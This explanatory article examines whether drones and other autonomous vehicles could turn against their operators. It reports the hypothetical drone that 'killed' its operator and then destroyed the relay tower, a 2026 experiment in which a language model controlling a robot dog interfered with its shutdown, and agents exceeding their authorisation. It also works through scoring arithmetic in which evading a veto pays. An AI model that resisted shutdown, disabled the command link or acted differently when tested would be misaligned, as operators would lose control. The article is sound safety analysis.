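The colonel was Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who had helped develop the Auto GCAS rescue system for fighter pilots. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), he told the audience that trainers gave a simulated drone points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. In his account, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

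The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published Hamilton's remarks, and they spread quickly. On 2 June it added a correction in which he called the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment", though he added that the outcome was plausible without one. Demarest's *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force and its partners might have run, but it found no evidence that the events had happened as Hamilton first described them.

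Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think the events could have happened that way. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security was also sceptical, but said that learning systems often do surprising things. In his experience, they more often follow their instructions literally or find a loophole in the scoring, and rarely turn on a controller out of some higher understanding. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

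### How a bad scoring rule could favour removing the operator

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for anything else, and its operator vetoes 40 percent of strikes. A drone that obeys earns an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 points for each site it finds, while one that evades the veto earns 10. Evasion therefore adds 4 points per site, so it still scores higher than obedience if the penalty for each evasion is less than 4 points. In general, for a reward *R*, a veto rate *p* and a penalty *c*, evasion scores higher whenever *c* < *pR*.

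Killing the operator would remove all later vetoes. If 20 sites remained, that would be worth 20 × 4 = 80 points, so a single penalty of 50 would be too small. A penalty of 1,000 would be large enough, but destroying the tower, as in the second half of Hamilton's story, would still gain 80 points. The designers would have to foresee and penalise every way of blocking the veto.

They could instead reward the drone for obeying. If it got 10 points for each veto it obeyed, the drone would gain nothing from evasion. At 12 points, obeying a veto would be worth more than a strike, so the drone could raise its score by proposing targets that the operator was sure to refuse.

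A better rule is to give points only for strikes that the operator has approved, so that killing the operator would end the scoring. Hamilton's story therefore also depends on a drone that can fire when it receives no message from its operator. If the weapon needs explicit approval that the drone cannot forge, the drone gains nothing by cutting the communications link. It could still earn points by misleading the operator into approving a bad target.

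The simulation would also have to include an operator who could be attacked. If it contained only terrain and missile sites, and the vetoes came from a random number generator, the drone could never learn to attack anyone. But a detailed simulation might make such an attack possible without its programmers noticing. If the attack took five particular choices in a row, with 10 options each time, a program choosing at random would carry it out about once in 100,000 attempts, and developers sometimes run millions.

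### The off-switch game

A drone designed only to maximize its score gains nothing from letting its operator veto its actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine for which a veto is useful, because it is designed to benefit a person but is uncertain what that person wants. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can either let it go ahead or switch it off.

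For example, a drone's software might estimate a 60 percent chance that a proposed strike is right, which would be worth 10 to the operator, and a 40 percent chance that it is wrong, which would be worth −10. Switching off would be worth 0.

| Choice | Average value to the operator |
|---|---|
| Strike without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Ask an operator who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

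Asking is worth 4 more than the best alternative, because the operator will stop the strike only if it is wrong. For an action of uncertain value *U*, which the person allows with probability *π*(*U*), the incentive to leave the off switch working is:

*Δ* = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

E is the average over everything the machine considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that *Δ* is never negative if the person always chooses correctly. It is positive if the machine also assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. But if the machine is certain that the action is good, asking has no benefit, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes bypassing the person the better choice.

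Operator error matters even when the software is uncertain. Suppose the software gives the strike a probability *p* of being right, where *p* is at least one half, and the operator judges wrongly with probability *e*. With the values in the example, asking the operator is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and striking without asking is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Asking is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the software's estimated chance of being wrong. At 60 percent confidence, the software should defer if the operator is wrong less than 40 percent of the time, but at 99 percent confidence, only if the operator is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Overconfident software would therefore stop deferring when a veto would be most useful.

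A vehicle sometimes should not defer to its passenger. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. An adult in a robotaxi is a harder case. Some passengers would press the switch out of panic, but others would have good reason to want one, as Elliot Slade did when his Waymo drove into a construction zone on a freeway.

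Later work weakened some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions about beliefs and human error are typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the machine and the person each see only part of the situation. The machine may then gain by disabling its switch even if the person reasons perfectly. For example, a drone's camera might show a missile launcher that the operator cannot see, and its software could treat the operator's veto as a mistake caused by missing information. The paper also shows that giving the operator more information does not always make the machine defer more often.

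*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes penalising any first move that permanently removes future options, such as disabling the switch. In an adapted version of the game, a small set of such rewards guarantees that the machine accepts shutdown. The proof covers machines that maximise those rewards, but training does not guarantee that a learned system will.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, examines a machine that treats its goal as settled and assigns no value to being corrected. For such a machine, a veto is only a loss, like the 4 points per site in the scoring example. Clark argues that a benevolent goal would not fully solve the problem. A machine with that goal would have a reason not to kill its operator, but it could still make vetoes less likely without hurting anyone, for instance by asking for permission when the operator was too busy to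 look closely. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common such machines are and that identifying an incentive does not predict what a machine will do.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, try to stop a machine from learning from interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

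Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour rather than part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Suppose a drone is deciding whether to approach a target. Once it arrives, carrying on is worth 10 and holding back is worth 0, and the operator makes it hold back 40 percent of the time. The drone discounts a reward one step away by a tenth.

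- A method called Q-learning values the approach by the best action available afterwards, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The interruptions make no difference.
- A method called Sarsa uses the action the drone actually takes next, which gives an average of 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4. The drone learns that interruptions are costly.

A drone trained by Q-learning in this way would gain nothing by attacking its operator, because it would value every strike as if the operator were not going to veto it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a modified version of Sarsa can be too.

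Some of those conditions are hard for a real vehicle to meet. The proof requires that the robot can get from any situation to any other, but a crashed drone cannot start flying again. The robot must also keep trying every action, so the override cannot work every time at first, although its reliability must rise towards 100 percent. A stop button that sometimes fails by design would be unacceptable on an armed drone, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulator. The proof also assumes that the designers chose the right reward, which the trainers in Hamilton's hypothetical scenario did not do.

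### Four things a real vehicle would need

For a vehicle to work against its operator on purpose, its software would need:

- an aim that extends beyond the next manoeuvre, so that a future veto matters
- some representation of the operator as a source of commands or vetoes
- actions that can weaken the operator's control, such as changing a radio setting or firing at a ground station
- training or reasoning that favours those actions because they weaken that control

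The software in the earlier cases meets few of these conditions:

| Software | Aim beyond the next manoeuvre | Representation of the operator | Ability to weaken the operator's control | Training or reasoning that favours doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS on the 737 MAX | No | Only as trim commands | Yes, by moving the stabiliser, but it could not block the cutout switches | No, fixed rules |
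| Flight computers on Qantas 72 | No | Only as sidestick movements | Yes, by limiting the captain's commands | No, fixed rules |
| Fire Scout | A stored route | Only as a radio link and commands | None reported | None reported |
| Uber's test car | Completing the route | Only as a takeover of the controls | None reported | None reported |
| Waymo's taxis | Completing the trip | As remote staff who answer questions | Partly, by choosing when to ask | None reported |
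| Dogfighting software on the X-62A | Winning the fight | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The lack of reported cases does not mean there have been none, because companies and air forces publish little about how they train their software. But each incident has a simpler explanation. MCAS would have moved the stabiliser in response to the same false reading even if the pilots had never touched the controls. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of how the software ranked its goals, not in response to anyone trying to stop them.

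Engineers could test for this in simulation by running the software through the same mission many times, with the operator able to veto strikes in only some runs. If the drone attacked the communication tower only when a veto was possible, the veto would be the likely reason. If it attacked the tower equally often in both kinds of run, the cause would probably be something else, such as mistaking the tower for a target.

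### Language models in control of robots

A large language model could meet several of the four conditions without anyone intending it. It can plan over many steps, and it has learned about operators, orders and off switches from its training text. If engineers also let it edit files or change settings on the vehicle, it may be able to affect its own communications. Whether it would use that ability against an operator depends on its training and instructions.

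There is little evidence from robots. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2026 that a language model directing a robot dog on patrol sometimes interfered with its shutdown after a person pressed the shutdown button. The researchers designed the experiment to look for this behaviour and ran only a few trials on the physical robot, so the results show that such interference can happen but give little indication of how often it would in ordinary use. The model may also have prioritised finishing the patrol over an instruction it did not treat as binding, which would be another conflict between goals.

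Other experiments show how poorly these models have handled physical tasks. In Butter-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, language models directed a wheeled household robot through errands such as delivering butter. The best model completed 40 percent of the tasks, while people averaged 95 percent. Models have improved since then, and even a model that navigates poorly can interfere with its controls through software.

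In several incidents in 2026, general-purpose AI agents working on computers also went beyond what their developers had authorised. These agents had tools and freedoms that flight control software lacks, so the incidents are better evidence about future drones that use a language model to plan missions than about any vehicle in the table.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them. Experts told the newspaper that the drone's AI, not a human commander, made the final decision to strike. Ukrainian officials found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage.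 Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack.

If this account is right, the drone failed to hit its target, but nothing suggests that it was working against the people who launched it. They apparently wanted it to reach the tanks, and an error in navigation or perception could explain why it hit the wall. Choosing the wrong target would have been a different failure, but still not opposition to its operators. A weapon that hits civilians because its users told it to is not acting against its users. These distinctions help engineers find the right repair, but they make no difference to the victims and do not excuse the people who launched the weapon.

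Autonomous targeting is spreading. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a test in Sweden in January 2026, in which a drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the mission's limits and started the system, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone kept its data link throughout, but the same method could work without one, which would make the drone almost immune to jamming.

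Without a link to the operator, however, nobody can veto a strike. The designers of such a drone have already removed the operator's control, so there is none left for its software to remove.

In September 2026 the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons. TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgement and control. A campaigner from Stop Killer Robots said the changes had substantially diluted the text.

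### American rules for armed drones

The US Department of Defense had considered the risk of disobedient machines before Hamilton's talk. Its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists "perverse instantiation", in which an AI system causes unintended harm to complete its mission, among the challenges of autonomy. It tells programme offices to ensure that an uncrewed vehicle cannot subvert authorised human command. In one of its examples, a vehicle learning to get around obstacles switches off human control and then has a collision that the operator could have prevented.

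Several of its other precepts would also block Hamilton's scenario:

- Weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of authorised software under criteria that the operator has set or checked.
- The system should engage only targets that an authorised person has defined in advance.
- The design should minimise the chance of firing on friendly forces.
- Newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until engineers have validated it.

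Letting software give consent could weaken the human veto if the operator's criteria were too broad. The precepts are also guidance, so a programme can depart from them if it explains why and the appropriate authority accepts the risk.

The US Department of Defense says it is "completely unknown" whether designers can achieve full autonomy while preventing a machine's goals from diverging from those of its users. It therefore requires people to keep command in case the goals diverge. It also says that a vehicle should never override human control. That rule is hard to reconcile with some of the protections described earlier. For example, a geofence that blocks an operator's order to fly over a crowd overrides human control for a good reason. One solution is for the person with authority over the mission to decide beforehand which limits a remote operator may lift.

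Separate Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are meant to minimise the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. They require thorough checks of hardware and software and realistic tests. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that this review process would have caught a drone like Hamilton's. It probably would catch a drone that attacked its operator in ordinary tests, but it is less certain to catch rare behaviour because, as the US Department of Defense concedes, no finite amount of testing will necessarily reveal everything a learning system might do.

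### Assurance when the software chooses its actions

Failure rates are of little use for assessing a system that selects its actions, for much the same reason that they do not work for human attackers. Software that benefited from evading a veto would do so when the veto was about to stop it. It might also behave differently in tests, if it could distinguish them from real missions and benefited from evasion only in real missions. A thousand test flights without incident would then be little evidence of how it would behave on real missions.

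Hazard analysis is more useful because it can rule out an action whatever the cause. A drone might fire on its own ground station because of a false position, an intruder, a mistaken identification or a bad scoring rule. In Leveson's terms, all of these produce the same unsafe control action, so engineers can impose one constraint, that the weapon must not fire towards the station. They could enforce it with a run-time monitor on separate hardware, provided the mission software cannot alter the monitor or the position data it uses.

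But engineers who protect the ground station and forget the relay tower repeat the mistake of Hamilton's trainers. A broader constraint would prevent the mission software from changing or damaging any part of the command link, and would keep the weapon locked unless there is a fresh, authenticated approval.

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, describes several kinds of argument that a developer could make in a safety case for advanced AI. A drone developer could argue that the software is incapable of interfering with its operator, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would not interfere even if it could. Engineers can support the first argument by showing which radios, files and weapons the software can reach. Showing that capable software can be trusted is much harder, because software can behave well in tests for more than one reason.

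The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" only when nobody has a clear way to regain control of an AI system. A drone that attacked its ground station would be a terrible accident, but it would not meet that definition if another crew could take over its control link or a fighter jet could shoot it down.

### How seriously to take the risk

Most software in present vehicles could not work against an operator on purpose, which is the best reason to consider the danger remote. Software such as MCAS has no long-term aim and no plan that an operator could obstruct. More capable systems, such as Waymo's, have shown no behavior that badly ranked goals or poor perception cannot explain. Even a system with an incentive to work against its operator would also need to find a way to do so and have the means to carry it out. The best-known story of a drone doing all this did not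 describe an actual test.

But the lack of real cases is weak evidence about vehicles with more capable software. A good record from 10,000 drones whose software cannot represent an operator is no evidence about a drone with that ability. The scoring example requires only a carelessly designed reward and a way to avoid the veto, and learning programs have often exploited such rewards. Developers are also giving drones more authority over their missions, and adding a language model could give a drone knowledge of operators and off switches that nobody deliberately included.

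Planning for a vehicle that acts against its operator on purpose takes relatively little extra work, because many of the precautions are worth having anyway. Requiring authenticated approval before firing also protects against intruders, and a separate monitor also protects against design errors. The risk in today's airliners and robotaxis is too small to justify diverting much effort from the problems of false data and poor perception. But engineers designing an armed drone whose software can plan a mission and change its own communications should treat interference with the operator as a hazard from the start.
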